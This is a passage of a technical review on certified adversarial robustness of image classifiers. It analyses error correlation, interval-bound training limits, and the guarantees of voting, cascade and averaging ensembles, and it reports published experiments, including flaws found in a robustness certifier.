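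Two models that both have high failure rates on cats will fail together more often than chance would predict. But differences between classes can explain only part of the overlap between models. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the error correlation φ equals the variance in difficulty divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. In Jin and colleagues' first example, p is 28.6% and the worst class fails 62% of the time. Differences between classes alone could then produce a φ of at most 0.47, and only if every class either failed 62% of the time or never failed. A more realistic standard deviation of 15 percentage points between classes would give a φ of about 0.11. The certified networks in CTBENCH had φ values of 0.68 and 0.75 on CIFAR-10, so if their classes differ by similar amounts, most of the overlap must come from differences between inputs in the same class.

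Jin and colleagues tried to reduce smoothed networks' error on their worst class by changing how the networks learn. They proved a bound on that error that depends on the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, which records how often the network mistakes each class for each other class. This eigenvalue rises when errors concentrate in a few classes. Their method trains the network for ten more passes through the data, with extra weight on the confusions that raise the eigenvalue most.

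In the first example, certified accuracy on the worst class rose from 38% to 46%, and overall accuracy rose slightly to 71.8%. Worst-class accuracy improved in every CIFAR-10 setting where the smoothed classifier had any certificates. But each class had only 50 test images, so the gain in the first example was only four images, from 19 to 23. The consistent improvement across settings is therefore more convincing than the size of any one gain. The results suggest that training causes some of the weakness in the worst classes, because a short period of further training can reduce it without lowering overall accuracy.

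### The constraint that interval bounds impose

Certified training can also restrict what a network is able to learn. Take two inputs between −1 and 1, and a small network without ReLUs:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = h₁ + h₂

The x₂ terms cancel, so y is 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. Interval bounds don't account for the cancellation and put y between −4 and 4. Propagation tightness is the ratio of the exact width to the interval width, which is 0.5 here. A value near 1 means the interval bounds are almost exact.

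To make the bounds exact in a linear network, training has to avoid weights whose effects cancel, even when they would help tell classes apart. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) derives the necessary and sufficient conditions on the weights and concludes that they restrict the network severely, which would explain why certified training lowers accuracy. Its experiments on ReLU networks show that training with interval bounds makes them much tighter, while training without them does not. The increase in tightness depends mainly on the size of the region for which the method computes bounds, and less on the perturbation radius the network is meant to withstand. SABR can therefore loosen the constraint by using a smaller region.

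Mao and colleagues measured how tightness relates to certified accuracy. At the smaller radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the less tight a network was, the higher its certified accuracy. The best networks had a tightness close to zero and relied on a stronger verifier for their certificates. At the larger radii, all the networks were much tighter and the relationship was unclear. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP's looser training raised natural accuracy from 48.5% with IBP to 54.3%, but certified accuracy only from 35.3% to 35.4%.

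At larger radii, certified networks also used fewer of their neurons. On CIFAR-10, every certified training method left fewer neurons active on clean images at 8/255 than at 2/255, whereas adversarial training did not. A low count is not always harmful, since TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP on MNIST at 0.1 and were still more accurate. But if a harder task requires more neurons, the network may be unable to recover those that training has switched off.

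The strongest evidence that the method itself can cause failures comes from artificial data. De Bartolomeis and colleagues trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in ten dimensions. The radii differed by 20 and the perturbations were at most 5 long, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. As they allowed perturbations in more directions, certified training fell further behind adversarial training, by up to 25 percentage points on clean inputs and 45 under attack. They attribute the gap to unstable ReLUs, for which the bounds are loosest. In related tests, the gap also grew when they allowed larger perturbations or moved the spheres closer together.

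There was no Bayes error or mislabelling, and adversarial training did much better with the same training set. However, these networks used a tighter relaxation than interval bounds, and the study reports error rates but not which inputs failed. Certified networks plausibly fail on the same points near a boundary, because loose bounds matter most there. The CTBENCH networks' φ was higher at 8/255 than at 2/255, which fits the idea that a stronger constraint makes networks more alike. But a larger radius also puts more images near a boundary, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

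### Which failures better training could remove

Better training cannot settle the class of an ambiguous image, or protect both images when two from different classes lie within twice the perturbation radius of each other. It also cannot correct a wrong label in the test set, though relabelling can. These cases probably make up a minority of the failures on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. All six CTBENCH networks failed to certify the same 23.5% of the test images, while the estimated Bayes error is at most about 5%.

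Changing the training objective could remove a bias towards easy inputs, and reweighting the classes could reduce the differences between them. Loosening the constraints that interval bounds impose has already improved certified accuracy at small radii, but it isn't clear how to achieve the same at large ones. Rare examples are an intermediate case, because more images of the same kind would probably help, but if the training set contains only one unusual dog, even a better algorithm may be unable to distinguish it from a labelling mistake.

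To separate these causes, researchers could train about twenty networks on CIFAR-10 with each of several methods, including interval-based training, adversarial training and randomized smoothing, varying only the random seed within each method. For each test image, they would record the share of each method's networks that fail at the same radius. Smoothing can be included because an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.435 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255 to a CIFAR-10 image, although this is a stricter requirement. For adversarially trained networks, they would count successful attacks, and they would also count these for the certified networks as a comparison.

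If only the interval-trained networks fail on an image, the likely cause is their training or its bounds. If every method fails, the next step is to check how people labelled the image in CIFAR-10H, a set of human judgements on the test images. Disagreement would point to ambiguity in the image. If people agree, the researchers could retrain all the networks with similar images added to the training set. An improvement across all methods would mean that the example had been too rare. If the failures remained, the researchers could vary the weight on hard examples during training, to see whether the original training had given too little weight to an image the networks could learn.

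No one appears to have done this. Most of the effort would go into training enough networks with each method to distinguish a consistently hard image from one that a few networks happened to miss.

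## What can be proved about combining certified models

Some rules for combining certified models into an ensemble preserve the members' guarantees, but at least one popular rule does not.

### Majority votes

A majority vote keeps the guarantee if more than half of its members have a certificate for the same label. Suppose five models vote on an image, and three have certificates for "cat" at radius ε. Those three will still answer "cat" for any altered image within that radius, so "cat" wins even if the other two change their labels. The same argument works for any number of models, as long as every certificate covers the same radius in the same measure of distance. The models can have different architectures and verifiers, because the argument uses only their labels and certificates.

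Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, prove a more general rule, which also covers votes with unequal weights. The ensemble returns the label with the most votes, y, and certifies it if, for every other label j,

certified votes for y > all uncertified votes + certified votes for j

The rule requires y to win even in the worst case, where an attacker moves every uncertified vote to the strongest rival. An answer can therefore qualify without a majority. Suppose three of seven models have certificates for "cat", three others have certificates for "dog", "fox" and "truck" respectively, and one has no certificate. "Cat" keeps at least three votes, and no rival can get more than two.

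Voting can certify fewer images than the best member does alone. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a majority vote of the six CTBENCH networks would certify the 5,913 images that at least four of them certified, or 59.1% of the test set. The best single network certified 64.4%.

The error correlation φ between pairs of models doesn't determine how many certificates a vote keeps. Mangal and colleagues give an example in which three models each certify 50 of 100 images. Exactly two of the models certify each of the first 75 images, so the vote certifies all 75. The table compares this with two other arrangements. In every row, each model certifies 50 images and φ is zero for every pair.

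| Arrangement | All three certify | Exactly two | Exactly one | None | Vote certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes overlap in pairs | 0 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| Independent failures (expected) | 12.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Successes overlap in threes or not at all | 25 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 25 |

In the bottom row, every image has a certificate from at least one model, but the vote certifies only a quarter of the images. Voting therefore works poorly for models that each specialise in different images, even though they rarely all fail together.

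### One perturbation against several members

A majority vote can also be robust when none of its models is. Suppose an attacker can shift one pixel value by up to 1 in either direction. Model A is wrong only for shifts above 0.8, model B only for shifts below −0.8, and model C only for shifts between 0.3 and 0.5. None of the models can be certified, but no single shift fools two of them, so the majority is always right. Counting certificates cannot show this because it counts every uncertified model as wrong, as if the attacker could choose a separate perturbation for each one.

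Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, certify the members together instead. They consider three ways of combining models:

- A unanimity ensemble answers only if all its members agree, and otherwise rejects the input.
- A majority ensemble answers if more than half agree, and otherwise rejects the input.
- An averaging ensemble adds up the members' scores and returns the class with the highest total.

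If a rejection counts as safe, an attack on a unanimity ensemble succeeds only if every member gives the same wrong answer to the same altered input, so one member with a certificate for the correct label is enough to prevent it. This guarantee is weaker than a certified vote's, because an attacker may still be able to make the ensemble reject an image it would otherwise classify correctly.

To certify an ensemble jointly, Jonas and Evans combine its members into one large network. Every member receives the same input, and an extra layer averages their scores. An existing verifier can then verify the whole ensemble as a single model.

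For example, suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 0.5 + δ in model A and by 0.5 − δ in model B, where the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1. Either model can be fooled alone, since each lead can fall to −0.5, but the average lead is always 0.5. Interval bounds would not show this, because they don't account for both leads depending on the same δ. Jonas and Evans mainly used linear bounds on the outputs in terms of the shared input, which lets such effects cancel.

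They also prove that a certificate for the averaging ensemble covers a unanimity ensemble with the same members. If every member gave the same wrong answer to some altered input, each would score that answer above the correct one. Their average score would then also favour the wrong answer, which the certificate rules out.

The result does not extend to majorities. If the correct class leads by 3 in one model and trails by 1 in two others, it wins on average but loses the vote. Jonas and Evans therefore had to certify majorities by counting individual certificates. With five models they could certify almost no images, largely because they had trained each model to resist attacks on only two of the ten digits, so three models rarely had certificates for the same image.

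Joint certification added little in their experiments. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, it certified 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points more images than checking for at least one certified member. The unanimity ensemble of ten models also rejected 9.7% of unaltered images. An exact verifier could in principle find more cases where no single perturbation defeats all the members, but the one they tried was too slow for all but very small networks.

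### Why a cascade's certificate can be false

A cascade appears to avoid the need for overlapping certificates. It runs its members in a fixed order and returns the first answer that comes with a certificate. If no member can certify its answer, the cascade returns the last member's answer without a certificate. A cascade of the six CTBENCH networks could report correct, certified answers on up to 7,650 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, because at least one network certifies each of these.

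However, Mangal and colleagues prove that a cascade's certificate can be false even when all its members' certificates are valid. Suppose inputs are points on a line and the radius is 1. Model A labels points below 0 "cat" and points from 0 upwards "dog". Model B labels all points below 5 "cat". The cascade runs model A first.

At the point 0.5, model A predicts "dog" but is too close to its boundary to certify that prediction. Model B predicts "cat" and is far from its own boundary, so the cascade returns "cat" with a certificate. At 1.2, which is 0.7 away, model A is far enough from its boundary to certify "dog", so the cascade returns "dog". Both models' certificates are correct, but the cascade has changed its answer within the radius it certified.

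Mangal and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness. It looks for a nearby input on which one member certifies a different label and no earlier member certifies anything. The attack can ignore most members that agree with the cascade's answer on the original input. Such a member can't certify another label nearby, because the certificate would also cover the original input, where the member gives the cascade's answer. The exception is the last member, which can change the cascade's answer without a certificate.

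A cascade could avoid false certificates by certifying an input only if all its members agree and the last member certifies it. But it would then certify no more inputs than its last member does alone.

Mangal and colleagues tested cascades of two to seven networks that Wong and colleagues trained in 2018. The success rates below are shares of the images on which the cascade was correct and reported a certificate.

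| Dataset and distance | Settings tested | Reported certified accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 5 | 65.4–96.3% | 81.9–88.9% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 3 | 74.5–75.6% | 40.9–52.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 4 | 20.8–64.9% | 10.5–17.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 3 | 49.9–58.7% | 2.7–3.6% |

In one MNIST setting, the cascade's reported certified accuracy was 96.3%, but it classified only 11.2% of images correctly under attack. Its best member alone had a valid certified accuracy of 95.5%. The training method probably contributed to such failures. Wong and colleagues trained each later network only on images that the earlier networks could not certify, so the later networks may be unreliable on images that an attack diverts to them.

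Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always lower than its best member's certified accuracy, but their results show this in only 7 of the 15 settings. The cascade could still be worse in the other eight, because a stronger attack might succeed on more images.

They propose replacing the cascades with their weighted voting rule. It never issues a false certificate if the members' certificates are valid, but the members need to overlap. When they learned the best weights for the networks in these cascades, nearly all the weight usually went to one network, and the vote certified no more images than that network did.

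### Averaging scores

Averaging uses more information than voting because it gives more weight to more confident models. *Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) examines when averaging gives an ensemble larger certificates than its members have.

Lipschitz-based certificates depend on the gap between the top class's score and each rival's, and on how quickly a perturbation can close it. This speed is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant L, the most any class's score can change per unit of distance. Two scores can approach each other at a rate of at most 2L, so if the top two scores differ by r, the prediction cannot change within a radius of r/(2L).

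This treats every direction alike. Petrov and colleagues instead use the set S of all gradients that the difference between two class scores can have. A gradient lists how quickly that difference changes with each pixel value. For a perturbation δ, the difference can change by at most

ρ(δ) = the largest value of c · δ for any gradient c in S

They call such a function S-Lipschitz. The model's certificate is the set of perturbations for which this change is at most the gap for every rival class. It can extend further in directions where the scores change slowly.

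Averaging two models averages their scores and their gradients. The ensemble can then certify every perturbation that either model certifies and more, certify only some of the perturbations that both certify, or fall between these extremes. If the models' scores are equally smooth, the outcome depends only on the gaps. These examples use three classes:

| Case | Model A: cat, dog, fox | Model B: cat, dog, fox | Average | Gaps of A and B | Ensemble gap |
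|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 |
| Same answer, same runner-up | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Same answer, different runners-up | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 |

In the top row, both models can withstand some perturbation, but the ensemble can withstand none. Petrov and colleagues prove that whenever members disagree about the top class, some choice of weights reduces the ensemble's gap to zero.

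Agreement on the top class prevents this loss. Suppose all members predict "cat" and a perturbation δ lies in every member's certificate. Then, for each rival class, every member's gap between "cat" and that class is at least as large as the change δ can cause in it. This remains true after taking the weighted average of the gaps and of the possible changes, so δ also lies in the ensemble's certificate. The argument fails when the members disagree, because their gaps are measured from different top classes.

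Gains are harder to get. If r is the largest gap of any member and there are K classes, the ensemble's gap cannot exceed

r + (1 − r)/2 − (1 − r)/(2(K − 1))

With ten classes, averaging could raise a gap of 0.2 to at most 0.56, but a gap of 0.9 to at most 0.94. Models that are already robust therefore gain little. Averaging helps most when the members agree on the answer but have different runners-up, as in the bottom row of the table.

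Petrov and colleagues compared the certificates of real ensembles of smoothed networks with those of their members. On CIFAR-10, averaging six networks gave a certificate smaller than every member's on 3.3% to 4.1% of images, depending on the noise level. On ImageNet, averaging three networks did so on 10.2% of images. The ensemble's certificate was larger than every member's on none of the CIFAR-10 images and 1.4% of the ImageNet images.

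Some of the lost certificates were for wrong answers. On one ImageNet picture, three networks gave three different answers, all wrong, and the ensemble's certified radius was almost 30 times smaller than its least robust member's. Petrov and colleagues suggest that low robustness on such ambiguous pictures may be appropriate.

Requiring the members to agree protects certificates, but it also prevents the ensemble from correcting mistakes. Averaging cannot change an answer that all the members give, so the ensemble repeats every misclassification they share.

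### Gradients that point in different directions

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, seem more optimistic. They identify diverse gradients and large confidence margins as the conditions for a robust ensemble. A margin is the correct class's score minus a rival's. Let M be the weighted average of the members' margins at one input, and G the length of the weighted average of those margins' gradients. Yang and colleagues also assume that the gradient of each class score changes by at most β per unit of distance. An averaging ensemble that classifies the input correctly is then robust within an ℓ2 radius r if, for every rival class,

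G ≤ M/r − βr

If the ensemble is robust within that radius, then

G ≤ M/r + βr

Both conditions come from approximating the margin by a straight line. An attacker who moves a distance r in the worst direction lowers the margin by about rG, and the curvature of the scores can throw this estimate off by up to βr². The conditions coincide only when the scores are linear (β = 0).

In this theorem, gradients are diverse if they point in different directions at the same input. The average of two gradients of length 1 has length 1 if they point the same way, about 0.71 if they are at right angles, and zero if they point in opposite directions. If two linear models have equal margins and gradients of length 1 at right angles, averaging the models gives a certified radius 41% larger than either has alone. Diversity isn't strictly necessary, because identical models with short gradients and large margins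 also satisfy the conditions.

Gradient diversity differs from failing on different test inputs, which φ measures across a whole dataset. The models with leads of 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ both lack a certificate for the same input, which counts as a shared failure, but their average is robust because their gradients are opposite. Two models can also fail on different images while their gradients point the same way on an image that both classify correctly, and averaging then does little to protect that image. The CTBENCH counts therefore can't show how many shared failures joint certification might recover. Gradient diversity cannot help if both models predict the same wrong class on the clean image.

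Yang and colleagues also prove that if two sufficiently smooth models are both correct and robust within the same radius, their average is robust within a larger one unless their gradients are nearly parallel. If one model is much more robust than the other, this guarantees an improvement only over the weaker model. For example, if two linear models both have a margin of 1 and perpendicular gradients of lengths 1 and 10, their radii are 1 and 0.1, and their equal average has a radius of only about 0.2. This is consistent with Petrov and colleagues' result that an ensemble's robustness often falls between that of its members.

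The two groups also apply randomized smoothing differently. Petrov and colleagues smooth each network and then average the results. Their certificates use the same limit on gradient length in every direction, so they cannot benefit from gradients that cancel. Yang and colleagues combine the models first and smooth the whole ensemble. This is valid for any way of combining models, even a cascade, because Cohen and colleagues' proof applies to any base classifier. But every noisy copy of the image must then pass through all the members.

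Smoothing with noise σ limits β to 2/σ², so the theorem applies but is not very precise. A margin cannot exceed 1, so the sufficient condition cannot hold for any radius above about 0.71σ. The usual smoothing formula can certify much larger radii, and Yang and colleagues use that formula to certify their ensembles. The theorem is therefore more useful for guiding training than for certifying a finished ensemble, and they designed a training loss around it.

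### When the certifier is wrong

All these results assume that the software issues certificates correctly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three faults in Leino and colleagues' published certifier, which calculates Lipschitz constants from a network's weights.

The most serious flaw was a programming error that affected networks with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. These changes cancel out, so they don't make the network more robust. But the certifier calculated far too small a Lipschitz constant and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks within that radius on 8,682 of the images it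 had certified.

Another error made the certifier accept any output whose class scores were all equal, at any radius, although such an output has no gap. An attacker who knew the network's weights could search for an input that produced such an output. The remaining error was that rounding could reduce the Lipschitz constant to zero if a network had very small weights.

Even without these faults, the certifier's method is not guaranteed to be safe, because it estimates how much each layer can stretch a vector, and its estimates approach the true value from below. If the estimates for eight layers were each 5% too low, the certified radius would be about 50% too large.

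Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement whose estimates approach the true value from above, and used a program verifier to prove the code correct. On an MNIST network trained with Leino and colleagues' own method for robust networks, it certified 95.74% of the test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original. The flaws therefore seem to matter mainly when someone has tampered with the network or the input.

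A faulty certifier can be a shared defect in an ensemble, of the kind that multiversion software was meant to avoid. If five models use the same certifier, one fault can invalidate all five certificates, and then the proof for majority votes no longer applies. If instead no certifier is used by more than two of the five models, and all five certify the same label, then a fault in one certifier leaves at least three valid certificates, which is still a majority.

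Using different certifiers does not help if they all have the same weakness. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect how the computer running them does arithmetic, such as the order and precision of operations, and use those details to mislead verifiers. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Attacking certified images on the system that will run the ensemble can expose such faults, because a single successful attack within the certified radius proves the certificate is false.

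## What ensembles of robust models gain in experiments

### A majority vote of certified networks

Mao and colleagues did not combine their six CTBENCH networks into an ensemble, but we can calculate from their counts how a majority vote would have performed. The vote certifies an image if at least four of the six networks certify the correct answer. The table gives percentages of the 10,000 test images.

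| Setting | Best single network | Vote of six | Vote of six if failures were independent | Vote of five, on average | At least one network certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 99.6 | 94.0 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.4 | 59.1 | 56.4 | 62.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.4 | 32.4 | 11.6 | 34.3 | 47.9 |

In all four settings, the vote of six certifies fewer images than the best single network. One reason is that a majority of six requires four certificates, while a majority of five requires only three. Removing one network therefore lets an image with exactly three certificates pass if the removed network is one of the three that did not certify it, which is true for half of the six possible choices. On average over these choices, the vote of five roughly matches the best single network on MNIST but still falls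 short on CIFAR-10. Even the best choice could certify no more than 64.8% of images at 2/255, compared with 64.4% for the best network alone.

Correlation between the networks' failures hurts the vote on MNIST and helps it on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at 0.3, the vote would certify 99.6% of images if the failures were independent, but the correlation removes all of the potential gain. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each network fails on about 65% of images. If those failures were independent, four networks would rarely certify the same image, and the vote would certify only 11.6%. It actually certifies 32.4% because the networks tend to succeed on the same images.

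The last column shows that the networks certify different images. On CIFAR-10, the share of images certified by at least one network is about 12 percentage points higher than the share certified by the best single network. A cascade cannot use those extra certificates safely, because an attacker may be able to change which network the cascade picks. A selection rule would be safe if it provably picked the same network everywhere within the perturbation radius, but it would then be another certified classifier, with its own failures. Nobody appears to have found a simple rule that selects the right network and keeps the guarantee.

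On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a vote among all six networks would certify fewer images than MTL-IBP alone and take over four times as long. Based on the times that Mao and colleagues report, certifying the test set on one graphics processor takes about 75 hours for MTL-IBP and 322 hours for all six networks.

### Averaging makes answers steadier under noise

Ensembles have done better with randomized smoothing. The main results are from 2021, when *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* showed that averaging several networks enlarges their certificates, even if the networks differ only in their random seeds.

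The method feeds each noisy copy of an image to all k networks, averages their class scores and records the class with the highest average. The usual smoothing formula then gives the certified radius.

To see why averaging helps, consider how far the correct class's score is ahead of its main rival's. This lead varies from one noisy copy to the next, and p_A is the share of copies on which it is positive. If all the networks have the same average lead and the same variance, the ensemble has that average lead too, but its variance is smaller by a factor of

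(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

Here ζ is the correlation between two networks' leads across noisy copies of the same image. The formula has the same form as the one for the variance of a vote, but ζ and the error correlation φ measure different things. Two networks could fail on the same test images and still respond differently to the noise, which would give them a high φ and a low ζ.

The effect on the radius is easy to calculate if there is only one rival and the lead follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Then p_A = Φ(m/s), so the certified radius is σm/s. Averaging multiplies this radius by

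√(k/(1 + ζ(k − 1)))

With ζ = 0.5, ten networks give a radius 35% larger than one network does, and no number of networks can increase it by more than 41%. Lower variance enlarges certificates for images that the networks tend to get right, but it can't correct a mistake they share. If m is negative, so that the networks are wrong on average, lower variance makes the wrong class win on even more of the copies.

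Giving a single network more noisy copies does not have the same effect, because it improves the estimate of p_A without changing p_A itself. In one example from the study, replacing a single network with 50 raised the expected radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many noisy copies raised it by 28%.

The next table shows certified accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 test images with σ = 0.5, for one ResNet110 network and for an ensemble that averages ten. Consistency training is Gaussian training with an added reward for similar outputs on different noisy copies of an image, and SmoothAdv attacks the smoothed classifier during training.

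| Training | ℓ2 radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 65.8% → 69.0% | 42.2% → 49.8% | 22.0% → 29.8% | 10.8% → 15.0% |
| Consistency | 63.2% → 65.0% | 48.8% → 49.4% | 36.0% → 38.6% | 22.4% → 26.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 52.6% → 52.4% | 46.0% → 45.8% | 37.2% → 38.8% | 28.0% → 30.4% |

The radius 0 column shows how often the smoothed classifier is correct, which helps separate corrected mistakes from steadier answers. With SmoothAdv, averaging corrected no mistakes on balance, so the gains at larger radii must come from larger certificates for images that the single network already classified correctly. With Gaussian training, accuracy rose by 3.2 points at radius 0 and by 7.8 points at radius 1.0, so steadier answers again account for much of the improvement. Some of the corrected images may also have been close calls, where lower variance raised the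 correct class's share of the noisy copies from just under half to just over half. The smaller gains for the other two methods make sense if their training had already made the networks less sensitive to noise.

The results on ImageNet are similar. Averaging three Gaussian-trained networks with σ = 1 raised accuracy at radius 0 only from 43.6% to 43.8%, a difference of one image in 500, but it raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 19.4% to 23.2%.

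These results seem to conflict with those of Petrov and colleagues, who found no CIFAR-10 image on which the ensemble had a larger certificate than every one of its members. But they smoothed each network before averaging, so smoothing had already averaged out the noise. Averaging the networks' scores on each noisy copy, before smoothing, reduces the noise in the base classifier, which raises p_A.

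In the study, ensembles of identically trained networks improved the average certified radius by up to 21% over their best member, and ensembles with mixed training methods improved it by up to 5%. These results do not support the idea that networks with different training methods make better ensembles, which we might expect if different failures were the main source of the gains. The comparison is not entirely fair, since a mixed ensemble may contain one network that is much better than the others and hard to improve on.

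Most of the benefit comes from the first three to five networks. The networks can be small. Three ResNet20 networks with Gaussian training did better than one ResNet110 with about twice as many parameters as the three combined. The study's certification procedure starts with 100 noisy copies and moves on to larger samples only if the result is still unclear. In a ten-network ensemble, if the first five networks agree on a copy, the other five don't run. These shortcuts made certifying the ensemble up to 67 times faster, so that it took less computation than certifying one network in the usual way. But a single network can also use the smaller samples, and then the ensemble needs about five times as much computation as the single network.

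Better training of a single network can match the effect of averaging several. At σ = 0.5, an ensemble of ten Consistency networks had an average certified radius of 0.756, almost the same as Sun and colleagues reported for a single network trained with the later CAT-RS method. However, the ensemble's accuracy at radius 0 was 2.7 points higher.

### Training the members to differ

Also in 2021, Yang and colleagues trained the members of an ensemble together to make the same perturbation less likely to harm all of them. Their method, diversity-regularised training (DRT), adds two loss terms for each pair of networks, based on the two conditions in their theorem. The first penalises the length of the sum of the two networks' margin gradients, and the second rewards a large lead for the correct class over the runner-up.

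Both terms apply only when both networks classify the noisy training image correctly. DRT is therefore designed to make correct answers harder to overturn and does not directly train the networks to misclassify different images.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one ResNet-110, the plain average of three, and the average of three trained with DRT. The noise level varies between columns because each column uses the level that worked best at that radius.

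| Base training | Ensemble | ℓ2 radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | One network | 78.9% | 47.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Gaussian | Three, plain | 80.8% | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Gaussian | Three, DRT | 81.5% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% |
| SmoothAdv | One network | 68.9% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| SmoothAdv | Three, plain | 71.8% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
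| SmoothAdv | Three, DRT | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |

Yang and colleagues call the gains from plain ensembles negligible, usually below 2%. That fairly describes their MNIST and ImageNet results, but on CIFAR-10 plain averaging beat a single network by more than 2 points in 10 of their 18 comparisons, and by up to 6.2 points. DRT improves most on plain averaging at the larger radii, adding 9 points with Gaussian training at radius 1.5 and 6 with SmoothAdv.

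The size of DRT's advantage depends on the baseline. At radius 1.5, the single SmoothAdv network in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* reached 28.0%, compared with 21.9% in the DRT study. The plain average of ten such networks reached 30.4%, within 0.1 points of three networks with DRT. The two studies may have trained SmoothAdv with different settings, so DRT might add less to a stronger baseline, although it reached this result with fewer networks.

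On ImageNet, DRT also has a clear drawback. Compared with plain averaging of three SmoothAdv networks, it raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 by 2.2 percentage points, from 28.2% to 30.4%. But it lowered accuracy at radius 0, which counts correct answers whether or not they are robust, by 5.4 points, from 55.2% to 49.8%.

When Yang and colleagues tested the two terms separately, both helped, and the gradient term mattered more at large radii. This doesn't prove that diversity caused the improvement, because the same term also penalises large gradients in each network, which would make the individual networks more robust. The researchers also adapted two earlier methods that encourage diverse gradients without regard to certification, and DRT certified 6 to 10 points more than these methods at large radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Targeting the quantities that determine the certificate appears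 more useful than making networks different in a general sense.

The more recent *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) instead trains five networks with different amounts of noise. Each learns from a teacher network's class probabilities, which, unlike a single correct label, show which classes look alike. The ensemble combines its members' probabilities using either a weighted average, which gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy, or the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the members' outputs. The geometric median limits the influence of one badly wrong member.

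On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the weighted version of CEAR certified 20% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 11% for one smoothed network and 16% for SWEEN, a weighted ensemble from 2020. CEAR is the newest of the ensembles discussed here, but Sadig and colleagues did not compare it with stronger ones. Its best result at radius 1.0, across all noise levels, was 25%. Five years earlier, an ensemble of three DRT networks had reached 39.5%, and a simple average of ten SmoothAdv networks had reached 38.8%.

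Varying the noise also had mixed results. At radius 1.0, it raised the weighted average's certified accuracy from 15% to 20% with σ = 1, but lowered the geometric median's from 25% to 17% with σ = 0.5. The five-member ensembles took about five times as long to run as a single network.

Sadig and colleagues also tested whether attacks on one member fool the whole ensemble. With ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.03 on CIFAR-10, such attacks succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR and 60% of the time against SWEEN. This suggests that CEAR's members share fewer weaknesses, but an attacker who targeted all the members at once might succeed considerably more often.

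### Choosing members with a verifier

Another option is to train more networks than needed and select those that rarely fail together. Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) did this with a verifier in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*. For each pair of networks, they checked whether any single altered input within the perturbation radius makes both wrong, which they call a mutual error. This is stricter than a shared failure, because the same perturbation has to fool both networks.

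To check a pair, they joined the two networks into one, much as Jonas and Evans did, and ran the verifier on the result. A network's uniqueness score is 100% minus the average share of tested images on which it had a mutual error with another member. The selection procedure repeatedly replaces a low-scoring member with a higher-scoring spare network.

Amir and colleagues trained ten small MNIST networks in the standard way, each with one hidden layer of 30 neurons, and divided them into two ensembles of five. They scored the networks on 200 images of the digit zero that all ten classified correctly, at six radii between 0.01 and 0.06. Replacing either of the two lowest-scoring members of the first ensemble with a high-scoring network from the second made the first ensemble more robust on 200 randomly chosen test images, which included other digits. Moving a low-scoring network into the second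 ensemble made that ensemble less robust. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by at most 0.2 points. Experiments with pictures of clothing gave similar results, with one exception that Amir and colleagues attribute to the verifier running out of time.

The procedure found better ensembles, but it may have done so by finding networks that were individually more robust. A network that is hard to fool will have few mutual errors with any partner, even if their failures coincide as often as chance would predict, or more often. This is a serious possibility because Le and Cao's MNIST networks differed greatly in robustness when only the random seed changed. To separate the two effects, one could compare each pair's mutual errors with the number expected by chance from the two networks' individual failure rates. If the selected networks still had unusually few mutual errors, the gain would come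 at least partly from the networks failing on different inputs.

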